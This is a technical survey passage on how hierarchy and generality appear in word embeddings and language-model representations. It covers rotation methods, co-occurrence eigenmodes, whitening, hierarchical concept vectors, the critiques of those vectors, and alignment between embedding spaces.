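When the underlying factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the data form a cloud with spikes, and varimax can line up the axes with those spikes. Rohe and Zeng (2020) make this point in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Statisticians had long objected that no rotation can be more meaningful than another because all rotations fit the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng reply that this is true only if the factors are Gaussian, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction.

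In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's image vectors have such preferred directions. They compared the vectors with copies, each rotated separately at random. The vectors for photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies, but those for images of random noise did not.

Independent component analysis (ICA) has a similar aim. It first whitens the vectors, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then rotates them to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied this to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. Car words scored highest on one of the resulting axes and Italian words on another, and *ferrari* scored high on both.

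To compare methods, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five top words on each axis and added an unrelated intruder. They divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. The ratio was 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. The choice of rotation did not affect accuracy on analogy questions when they used all 300 coordinates, because rotations preserve inner products. When they kept only each word's ten largest coordinates, accuracy was 0.37 for ICA and 0.13 for PCA.

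Axes of this kind suit topics such as cars, because most words have nothing to do with any given topic. But every noun is general to some degree, so there is little reason to expect varimax or ICA to put generality on a single axis.

### From counts to axes

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the principal axes from the counts. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all co-occurrences that belong to words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the share that involve word $i$. They define

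$$M_{ij}=\frac{2\,(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}$$

$M_{ij}$ is zero if words $i$ and $j$ occur together exactly as often as their frequencies predict, and it approaches 2 if they occur together far more often. In a simplified version of word2vec training, the inner product of the two word vectors approximates $M_{ij}$.

The axes then come from the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one per word. Multiplying it by $M$ scales every weight by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector $\phi$ with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives one axis of the embedding, on which word $i$ has the coordinate $\phi_i\sqrt{\lambda}$. An embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ axes with the largest eigenvalues.

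Nava and Wyart's main assumption is that $M_{ij}$ is positive, depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet, and falls as this number grows. In English Wikipedia, the average $M_{ij}$ for words $d$ links apart is roughly $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. This formula gives 0.57 for words one link apart and 0.17 for words two links apart, which means they occur together 1.8 and 1.2 times as often as they would by chance.

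The assumption doesn't distinguish general words from specific ones. *Dog* is one link from its hypernym and from each of its hyponyms, and it has the same $M$ with all of them. Any generality axis must therefore come from the shape of the tree.

### Swapping subtrees

Suppose every word in the tree has two children, down to a bottom level where all branches end. Swapping the two subtrees below any word doesn't change any distance, so $M$ stays the same. This symmetry restricts what the eigenvectors can look like.

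Multiplying a list of weights $x$ by $M$ gives word $i$ the new weight $\sum_j M_{ij}x_j$. If all words on the same level start with equal weights, they still have equal weights afterward, because each word on a level has the same number of words from each level at each distance from it. Multiplying by $M$ therefore turns any list of this kind into another of the same kind, so some eigenvectors of $M$ vary only with depth. These are called depth modes here.

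Other lists supply the branch modes by contrasting two branches. Suppose the words on the bird side of *animal* have positive weights, their counterparts on the fish side have equal negative weights, and all other words have zero. *Plant* is as far from each bird word as from its fish counterpart, so their contributions cancel and *plant* keeps a weight of zero. The bird and fish weights stay equal and opposite.

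Depth modes and branch modes account for every eigenvector. For example, a tree with four levels has 15 words and therefore 15 eigenvectors. Four are depth modes, and the other 11 are branch modes: three for the split below the root, two for the split below each of its two children, and one for the split below each of its four grandchildren.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for months. How often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them, and this symmetry arranges their embeddings in a circle.

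Nava and Wyart also prove the order of the modes. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth mode whose weights are all positive, because all entries of $M$ are positive. The leading branch modes come after it, ordered from coarse to fine, so plants versus animals comes before birds versus fish. This is because the matrix for a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for a larger one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix never lowers its largest eigenvalue.

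The remaining depth modes are at right angles to the all-positive mode, so each must have both positive and negative weights. These are the modes that can give general words and specific words opposite signs. The general theorem doesn't determine their place in the order, but for an exponential curve like the one above, Nava and Wyart prove that none of them has a larger eigenvalue than the root's leading branch mode.

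### Three words

The smallest case is a root with two children. Let $M$ be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the root with a child, and 0.25 for the two children. A depth mode has some weight $r$ for the root and the same weight $c$ for both children, so it must satisfy

$$r+c=\lambda r,\qquad 0.5\,r+1.25\,c=\lambda c$$

These equations give $\lambda^2-2.25\lambda+0.75=0$, with solutions 1.84 and 0.41. The branch mode has weights of opposite sign for the two children, and its eigenvalue is $1-0.25=0.75$.

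| Eigenvalue | Weight of root | Weight of first child | Weight of second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.41 | 0.77 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The leading axis is nearly constant, with coordinates of 0.87 for the root and 0.74 for each child. The weakest axis separates general from specific most clearly, with 0.49 for the root and −0.29 for each child. A two-dimensional embedding would drop the weakest axis and keep only the small difference on the leading one. Centring removes the constant part and leaves two axes, one for the branches (eigenvalue 0.75) and one for depth (0.42), so the generality axis is still the weaker one.

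Rotating the axes can't make this contrast stronger. To score an axis, *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) multiplies each pair of words' coordinates on it by the inner product of their vectors, then adds up the results. The total over all axes is the same for every rotation, so a rotation only redistributes it among them. In the three-word example, the weakest axis has 4% of the total.

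More branches make the problem worse. If the root has ten children and $M$ takes the same values as before, nine branch modes have an eigenvalue of 0.75, and the contrast between the root and its children ranks last of the eleven modes, with an eigenvalue of 0.18.

### A tree with fifteen words

The curve fitted to Wikipedia gives the following eigenvalues for a tree with four levels and two children per word.

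| Position | Eigenvalue | What the axis separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | nothing clearly: weights of 0.37, 0.40, 0.29 and 0.16 from the root down |
| 2 | 3.4 | the two halves of the tree |
| 3 and 4 | 2.7 each | the two branches within each half |
| 5 | 2.2 | general from specific: weights of 0.61, 0.28, −0.14 and −0.22 from the root down |
| 6 to 9 | 1.8 each | the two words in each pair at the bottom |
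| 10 to 15 | 1.7 or less | finer contrasts between levels and branches |

The fifth axis orders all four levels correctly. The first axis puts the root's children above the root, because it mostly reflects how central a word is, and the root's children have more close relatives than the root does. A researcher who looked only at the top three or four axes would find topics and centrality, and might conclude that the embedding has no generality coordinate.

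Centring the fifteen vectors on their mean moves the contrast up to fourth place, with an eigenvalue of 2.4. The weights become 0.64, 0.41, −0.01 and −0.18, which are still in the right order.

Distance from the mean tracks generality less well in this example. It is 1.29 for the root, 1.26 for its children, 1.28 for its grandchildren and 1.34 for the words at the bottom. The bottom level is furthest out, but the root is further out than the two levels directly below it. So even when the vectors follow the tree exactly, distance from the mean may not order them by generality, while a coordinate along the right axis can.

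### When single axes are undetermined

The third and fourth eigenvalues in the table are equal, so they determine the plane that contains the corresponding axes but not the axes themselves. Suppose one mode separates flowers from trees and the other separates birds from fish. Any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Their sum, for example, separates flowers and birds from trees and fish. PCA will return some pair of perpendicular axes in the plane, but which pair depends on tiny irregularities in the counts.

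Whitening is the extreme case, because it makes all variances equal. PCA then can't distinguish one axis from another, so ICA has to use finer features of the cloud, such as heavy tails.

Even when eigenvalues differ, noise can turn an axis if the gap between them is small. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between an eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour, and $\lVert E\rVert$ the size of the noise, meaning the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. If the noise is smaller than half the gap, a theorem by Davis and Kahan limits the angle $\theta$ between the true axis and the one that PCA finds:

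$$\sin 2\theta\le\frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\gamma}$$

Nava and Wyart give the limit as $\sin\theta\le\lVert E\rVert/\gamma$, which is slightly too strict when $\gamma$ is the gap of the noise-free matrix. The fifth axis has a gap of about 0.4 to the next eigenvalue, so noise of size 0.1 can turn it by at most 15°. The gap between the third and fourth axes is zero, so the theorem gives no limit for either one alone. The limit for the plane they span depends on the gap between their shared eigenvalue and the others, which is about 0.5.

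A fair comparison between theory and data therefore has to use subspaces. Nava and Wyart take the first $k$ eigenvectors from the theory as the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and the first $k$ from the data as the columns of $U_k$, and calculate

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^{\top}V_k\rVert_F^2$$

The right-hand side sums the squares of all inner products between the two sets of eigenvectors and divides by $k$. The result is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, even if the individual axes differ. For fifteen words and a random subspace, it averages $k/15$. Some values of $k$ still split a group of equal eigenvalues. At $k=3$, for example, the theoretical set includes only one axis from an undetermined pair, so the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

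### Tests on WordNet subtrees

Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in English Wikipedia up to sixteen words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They kept 11,735 nouns, each matched to a single WordNet meaning. They gave every meaning a single parent and closed the gaps left by words they had dropped. They then sampled fifteen-word subtrees from the resulting tree, with exactly two children for each word above the bottom level. Only 21 root words had such subtrees, and Nava and Wyart took up to 5,000 subtrees from each.

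For every subtree, the test compares the inner products of the word vectors with those the fitted curve predicts. The score is the sum of $g(k)-k/15$ over all fifteen values of $k$, which is 7 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random subspaces.

One shuffled baseline assigns vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. A second, stricter baseline keeps the same fifteen vectors but puts them in random positions in the tree. The second baseline can do better than chance because a nearly constant first mode looks the same however the words are rearranged.

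The real vectors agreed with the theory better than both baselines did. With subtrees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most of them still agreed with the theory better than the stricter baseline did. Using a power law for the curve instead gave similar results. Nava and Wyart also checked whether words close together in the tree co-occur more often only because their common hypernym is more specific. When they compared pairs whose common hypernym was at the same depth, $M$ still fell with distance. They ran the same analysis on vectors from Gemma, a language model.

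These results are good evidence that co-occurrence follows the WordNet tree closely enough to shape the main axes, but weaker evidence for a generality axis. The score combines depth modes and branch modes, and if the first four modes matched perfectly, $g(5)$ would be at least 0.8 even if the fifth were missing from the data. Nava and Wyart don't report a separate score for the fifth mode, and they didn't test any axis on HyperLex or WBLESS. The fifth mode could be tested by itself, because in the theory no other mode has the same eigenvalue.

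Nava and Wyart also calculated the vectors from the eigenvectors of $M$ instead of using ordinary word2vec training, and fitted the curve to the same $M$. The experiment therefore tests whether the counts have the assumed structure, but not whether training reproduces it. They kept 2,048 dimensions rather than the common 300, which makes a weak axis more likely to survive.

The subtrees are also unusually regular. In the rest of WordNet, sibling branches differ in size and shape, so swapping them changes distances, and the modes no longer separate exactly into depth and branch modes. The evidence is also narrower than the large number of subtrees suggests, because subtrees with the same root can share many of their words.

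### Finding a weak axis with reference words

A generality axis can be found even if it has low variance, as long as one knows which words should lie at its ends. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) compares three methods that rotate word vectors to bring out interpretable dimensions. The simplest approach is the flat version of Țifrea and colleagues' procedure, which subtracts the average vector of the specific words from that of the general words and uses the result as the axis.

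In the three-word example, the root is the general word and its two children are the specific words. The children's branch coordinates are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average. After centring, the difference between the root and this average lies exactly along the depth axis, even though depth is the weaker of the two axes. The same happens in a larger regular tree if the words on each level are spread evenly over the branches.

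The axis tilts when the reference words are chosen unevenly from the branches. If the first child is the only specific reference word, the axis turns 38° towards the contrast between the branches. The root then has the coordinate 0.42, the first child −0.58 and the second child 0.17, although the two children are equally specific.

Specific words taken from the bottom of WordNet could tilt the axis in this way, because many of them name plants and animals. Their average therefore contains a contrast between living things and everything else. If this contrast resembles the top split in the theory, it has a larger eigenvalue than the depth contrast. Drawing equal numbers of specific words from each major branch, such as animals, artefacts and activities, would cancel much of the contrast between living things and everything else.

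## Centring and whitening in language models

Finding an axis with reference words requires measuring lengths and angles. For the word vectors discussed so far, these have been fixed up to a shift or a rotation, but training a language model does not determine them even to that extent.

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's last layer turns the text $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $\lambda(x)$. Each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, also of $d$ numbers, and its score is the inner product of the two. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

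$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y')}}$$

### What the softmax leaves free

Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $\beta$, and replace the two kinds of vector by

$$g(y)=A\gamma(y)+\beta,\qquad \ell(x)=A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The new scores are

$$\ell(x)^{\top}g(y)=\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)+\lambda(x)^{\top}A^{-1}\beta$$

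The last term is the same for every token, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor and cancels. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for the new vectors as for the old ones.

In two dimensions, for example, we can triple the first coordinate of every unembedding vector, divide the first coordinate of the hidden state by three, and then subtract (3, 2) from every unembedding vector.

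| | Original | After stretching | After stretching and shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, −2) |
| *dog* | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Hidden state | (1, 1) | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, 1) |
| Score of *dog* minus score of *animal* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of *animal* | 2 | 6 | 3.61 |
| Length of *dog* | 2.24 | 3.61 | 0 |
| Distance between the words | 2.24 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

*Dog* is 2.72 times as likely as *animal* in all three columns. But the stretch reverses the order of the two lengths, and it also changes the distance between the words, which no isometry can do. In 2,048 dimensions, rotations and shifts have about 2.1 million free parameters, while invertible matrices and shifts have about 4.2 million. The other 2.1 million describe an inner product, which someone has to choose before lengths and angles are defined.

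Some readings do not require such a choice. Ranking tokens by the inner product of their unembedding vectors with a fixed hidden state gives the same order in every equivalent copy of the model, and so does ranking them by the inner product with the difference between two hidden states. One could therefore look for a generality axis among the hidden states by subtracting the average state before specific words from the average state before general ones. It is also safer to ask whether a concept forms a direction at all. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat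 as the same.

### Choosing an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used the meanings of concepts to choose an inner product. They required causally separable concepts to have perpendicular directions, where two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover every combination of English or French with male or female, but the change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not.

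Checking this for every pair of concepts would be impractical, so they added an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The token's coordinates for separable concepts should therefore be uncorrelated. They draw all tokens with equal probability, because separable concepts may well be correlated in running text. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, this leads them to centring and whitening:

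$$g(y)=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mu),\qquad \ell(x)=\Sigma^{1/2}\lambda(x)$$

The argument doesn't fully determine this formula. Requiring right angles between $d$ separable concepts leaves $d$ numbers free, one scale for each concept. Park, Choe and Veitch set the scales so that every concept has the same variance over the vocabulary, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. Other scales would keep the right angles but change the lengths.

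Whitening does have a property that makes it attractive whatever one thinks of separable concepts. The inner product of two whitened vectors is $(\gamma-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\gamma'-\mu)$. If we first transform the whole vocabulary by an invertible matrix $B$ and a shift, the shift disappears with the mean, and $\Sigma$ becomes $B\Sigma B^{\top}$. The inner product becomes

$$(\gamma-\mu)^{\top}B^{\top}\,(B\Sigma B^{\top})^{-1}\,B(\gamma'-\mu)=(\gamma-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\gamma'-\mu)$$

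Whitening gives the same lengths and angles in every equivalent copy of the model, much as the Fréchet mean gives the same centre in every translated copy of a hyperbolic embedding. Whitening with a mean and covariance that gave common tokens more weight would also have this property.

Whitening can reverse a ranking of words by generality. Suppose the average general word minus the average specific word is (1, 1), and the vocabulary has variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Measured from the mean, one word is at (3, 0) and another at (0, 2). Without whitening, their dot products with (1, 1) are 3 and 2, so the first word ranks as more general. Whitening divides each coordinate's contribution by its variance, which gives 0.33 and 2, so the second word ranks higher. This may be an improvement if the first coordinate mostly reflects word frequency,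 as the top axes of ordinary word vectors often do.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested whitening on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using 27 concepts. They estimated each concept's direction from word pairs such as *king/queen*. One concept was word frequency, estimated from pairs of common and less common synonyms such as *bad/terrible*. After whitening, the directions of most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which may be a side effect of the starting values or training. But under the ordinary inner product, frequency overlapped heavily with many separable concepts, and whitening greatly reduced this overlap. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary inner product didn't reflect meaning at all, while the whitened one still did.

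They also added the male-to-female direction to the hidden state after "Long live the". When they added a large enough multiple, *queen* replaced *king* as the most likely next word. However, generality was not among the 27 concepts. Of those, the relation between a thing and its part, as in *bus/seats*, most clearly failed to form a direction.

### A vector for each concept

*Animal* has no natural opposite, so word pairs like *king/queen* can't define its direction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead start from the set of tokens that belong to a concept. The set for *mammal* contains *dog*, *cats* and *Tiger*, and the set for *animal* contains all of these and more.

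Adding the vector for *animal* to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of *dog* and *cat*. This is possible only if all animal words have the same inner product with the vector. All other words must likewise share a single value, and one can choose the origin so that this value is 0. Park and colleagues then fix the length of the concept vector $\ell_w$ by requiring

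$$\ell_w^{\top}g(y)=\begin{cases}\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{if token } y \text{ belongs to } w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Now take the step from *animal* to *mammal*, $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Adding this step to a hidden state raises the odds of mammals against other animals. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should leave those odds alone, so in the chosen inner product the two must be perpendicular:

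$$\ell_{\text{animal}}^{\top}\,(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

Park and colleagues also prove that the step from *animal* to *mammal* is perpendicular to the step from *mammal* to *dog*.

To test this, they took the WordNet concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Each concept's set contains the words for it and for everything below it in WordNet, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They whitened the vectors and estimated each concept vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the concept's words lie close together and far from the rest.

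Park and colleagues first estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the concept and 0 for words outside it, the unseen words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the average for the unseen words fell to about 0. So the concepts have directions that carry over to new words.

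Next, they calculated the effect of adding a vector of length 1, pointing from *plant* to *animal*, to any hidden state. On average, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise by a factor of about 170, and the odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly change. The odds for individual mammal-reptile pairs do change, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in the change in log odds, compared with 1.41 for two tokens drawn at random from a whitened vocabulary. *Cat* and *dog* therefore don't count as animals to exactly the same degree, but the differences are small compared with the gap between animals and plants.

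Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step to its child. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and also for verbs, in both Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. The method applies only to the final layer and to concepts whose words are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore can't handle *Babe Ruth* as a kind of baseball player.

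### Length instead of a shared axis

If the step to a child is perpendicular to the parent's vector, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert\ell_{\text{mammal}}\rVert^2=\lVert\ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2+\lVert\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$$

A child's vector is therefore at least as long as its parent's. If *animal* has length 1 and each step below it also has length 1, *mammal* has length 1.41 and *dog* 1.73. General concepts have shorter vectors than specific ones, so length is again a kind of radius.

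One could also measure a concept's generality by counting its steps from the root of the hierarchy. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, break down the vector of a cat photograph into *animal*, the step from *animal* to *mammal* and the step from *mammal* to *cat*. They impose the right angles and equal spacing between siblings as design conditions. For a tree with $L$ levels and at most $b$ children per concept, this needs at least $L+b-1$ dimensions, which is 38 for WordNet, far fewer than the 768 in the CLIP model they consider.

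A single axis for generality doesn't fit this picture. Park and colleagues note that their concept vectors are similar to plain averages of the whitened word vectors. Suppose every animal word belongs to exactly one child of *animal*, such as *mammal* or *bird*. The average for *animal* is then a weighted average of its children's averages. On any axis, a weighted average lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so no axis can rank *animal* above all its children. *Animal* can still have the shortest vector. Similarly, in the hyperbolic disc with a root at the centre and many leaves around it, distance from the centre tracks generality, but position along a single axis does not.

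This is compatible with the depth axis that Nava and Wyart's theory predicts for word co-occurrence. In that theory, the word *animal* has its own vector, which can lie off to one side of the vectors for *dog* and *robin*. Park and colleagues' vector for *animal* instead summarises all the animal words, including *animal* itself.

The length of a concept vector is also less informative than it seems, because it depends on the number of words in the set. After whitening, the vocabulary has variance 1 along every direction. Suppose the theory holds exactly, so that a share $p$ of the tokens has coordinate $b$ along the concept's direction and the rest have coordinate 0. The variance is then $b^2p(1-p)$, which gives

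$$\lVert\ell_w\rVert=b=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A concept with 1% of the tokens would have a vector of length 10.1, and one with 0.1% a vector of length 31.6, whatever the words mean. Counting the words that WordNet lists under each concept would give the same ranking without a language model. Real concept vectors don't fit the theory exactly, so their lengths may reflect more than this count. Checking this would require comparing them with the lengths for shuffled vectors and sets of the same size. Park and colleagues test projections and angles, but not whether length follows WordNet level.

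### The objection from high dimensions

Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Whitening brings a vocabulary closer to this pattern by removing the few dominant directions that give unrelated words large cosines. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the right angles Park and colleagues report are therefore trivial, and that random data gives similar results. An earlier critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied the same formulas to other sets of words, such as words for emotions.

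Kiho Park conceded in a reply that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines. The later version has three.

The first baseline replaces the parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine is then far from 0, even though almost all pairs of vectors in the space are nearly perpendicular, because the test compares $r$, the vector of the supposed parent, with $\ell_w-r$, which also contains $r$. If $\ell_w$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. General near-orthogonality would therefore make the test fail, so this baseline rules out the simplest version of the objection. Park's answer about emotions is similar. The cosine between *sadness* and the difference *sadness* minus *joy* is 0.68, close to the 0.71 it would be if *sadness* and *joy* were perpendicular and equally long.

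The second baseline shuffles the word vectors but keeps the sets nested, and here the critics have a point. Park and colleagues give the example of a child concept {*dog*, *sandwich*, *running*} and a parent that also contains *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. Treat the six vectors as random, so that each has a squared length of about $d$ and different ones are nearly perpendicular. With $v_z$ for the average of the child's three vectors and $v_w$ for the average of the parent's six,

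$$v_w^{\top}v_z\approx\frac{3d}{6\times3}=\frac d6,\qquad \lVert v_w\rVert^2\approx\frac{6d}{6^2}=\frac d6$$

The two are equal, so $v_w^{\top}(v_z-v_w)$ is about 0. A nonsensical hierarchy can pass the test just because one set contains the other, as the shuffled vectors did.

In the third baseline, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones gave cosines of around −0.2. They conclude from this difference that the right angles reflect meaning after all.

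The result shows that meaning matters, but it may show only that each concept's words form a cluster. For random vectors, the calculation above gives a cosine of −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent. The cosine is negative because the parent's average contains random variation from its sample, and the child's average shares only some of that variation. Real animal words have a lot in common, so any large sample of them has nearly the same average and this variation hardly matters.

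Once the averages are reliable, the test is easy to pass. If the children's sets together make up the parent's, and $s_z$ is the share of the parent's words that belong to child $z$, then

$$\sum_z s_z\,v_w^{\top}(v_z-v_w)=v_w^{\top}\Big(\sum_z s_zv_z-v_w\Big)=0$$

This holds for any vectors and any inner product, because the parent's average is the weighted average of its children's. The inner products for individual children can differ from 0, but their weighted average must be 0. This isn't an exact account of Park and colleagues' test, because discriminant analysis doesn't return plain averages and they left out concepts with few words. When they centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines moved away from 0, so their result depends on whitening. Still, a fairer control would use nested sets of related words that have no is-a relation, such as hospital words within the words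 for city life. If those gave equally small cosines, the right angles would be a property of nested clusters and not specific to is-a relations.

Sibling concepts provide better evidence that Gemma's vectors reflect WordNet. The vectors for *mammal* and *bird* have a substantial cosine similarity, and similarity across the hierarchy generally follows distance in WordNet. In the shuffled vocabulary, sibling vectors are nearly perpendicular, because neither set contains the other. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which concept is more general.

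### The same pattern from co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart offer a different explanation of the right angles. Park and colleagues derived them from what adding a concept vector to a hidden state should do. Nava and Wyart calculated word vectors using only their fitted curve for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet, then applied the same test with the same 70% samples. The steps from parent to child were close to perpendicular to the parent's vector, but not exactly so, even with no noise in the counts. When the parents were shuffled, the cosines were well away from 0, as in Gemma.

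Word statistics are therefore enough to produce the pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that language models have a special mechanism for hierarchies. It also gives little support to Nava and Wyart's own theory, since many other arrangements of nested clusters would produce it.

Their theory also predicts the order of the main axes, which is a more demanding test. They compared the leading axes of Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors with the predicted ones, using the same fifteen-word WordNet trees as for word2vec. Across the trees, the axes agreed with the theory considerably better than after shuffling. In a small tree of organisms, the first axis had the same sign for nearly all the words, and later axes separated plants from animals and then finer groups.

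Nava and Wyart used whitened vectors for these results, and report similar conclusions without whitening. Whitening equalises the variances only over Gemma's whole vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a small tree of fifteen related words can still have main axes along which its vectors vary most. As with word2vec, though, the agreement doesn't establish that there is a separate depth axis.

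## Carrying a reading to another model or vocabulary

A generality axis found in one embedding doesn't work in another, even if the only change is a new training run, because the coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond. One remedy is to choose the axis again in the new space, using the same reference words. Another is to align the two spaces by fitting a map between them, then use the map to carry the old axis across. Alignment requires words that both embeddings share, but it doesn't require knowing which of those words are general.

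### When the two methods agree

Suppose the new embedding is an exact isometric copy of the old one in flat space, so that a word at $x$ is now at $Qx+t$, where $Q$ rotates or reflects. The averages of the general and specific reference words, $g$ and $s$, move in the same way. The axis chosen afresh is then

$$(Qg+t)-(Qs+t)=Q(g-s)$$

which is the old axis carried over by $Q$. Rotations preserve inner products, so every difference between two words' readings is the same as before.

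This result requires an exact isometry, the same reference words in both spaces, and averages that move with the words under the isometry. Averages in flat space always meet the last condition, but ordinary averages of coordinates in the hyperbolic disc don't, so one has to use Fréchet means and hyperbolic midpoints there.

If the new space is a stretched copy of the old one, the two methods still produce the same axis, but its readings change. Suppose the axis is (1, 1) and two words are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their readings are 1 and 2, so the second word is more general. Tripling every first coordinate moves the axis to (3, 1) and the words to (3, 0) and (0, 2). The readings become 9 and 2, which reverses the order. Only the vector (1/3, 1) gives the original readings of 1 and 2 in the new space.

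A vector for reading a concept therefore needs a different rule from a vector that one adds to a hidden state to change a model's output, which researchers call steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the two rules as

$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

where $\delta$ is a steering vector, $w$ a reading vector, and each $M$ the linear part of a map fitted from one model to the other. If the maps are a rotation and its inverse, the rules coincide.

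Sadeghi and Becker carried vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models from different families. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text, without labels for either concept. The carried reading vectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own vectors, while the carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. Part of this difference arises because the reading scores were close to their maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, the reading vectors kept 65 to 79%, still more than the steering vectors in nine of twelve cases.

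Their results also count against using a plain difference of averages as a reading axis. Within each model, the difference of averages ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 60 to 89% of the time. The best vectors that also accounted for the spread within each class did so 96 to 98% of the time. Generality may behave differently, but the same comparison would be easy to run with general and specific reference words.

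### Fitting a rotation

The standard way to align two flat embeddings is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Take the words that both embeddings contain and centre each set of vectors. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the two vectors of word $i$, the method looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Qx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

Since $Q$ doesn't change any lengths, this is the same as maximising $\sum_i y_i^{\top}Qx_i$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

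$$\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}=UDV^{\top},\qquad Q=UV^{\top}$$

In other words, one calculates the matrix on the left and leaves out the stretch $D$. Suppose *animal*, *dog* and *cat* are at (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) in one embedding, and at (−2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the other. The matrix and the resulting rotation are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-6\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

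Replacing the stretch factors 6 and 2 with 1 leaves a quarter turn anticlockwise, which moves all three words to their new positions.

The 40 WordNet reference words are enough to choose an axis but not to align two spaces. After centring, they span at most 39 dimensions, so in a hundred-dimensional embedding they leave the rotation undetermined in at least 61. Fitting the rotation on thousands of ordinary shared words is better.

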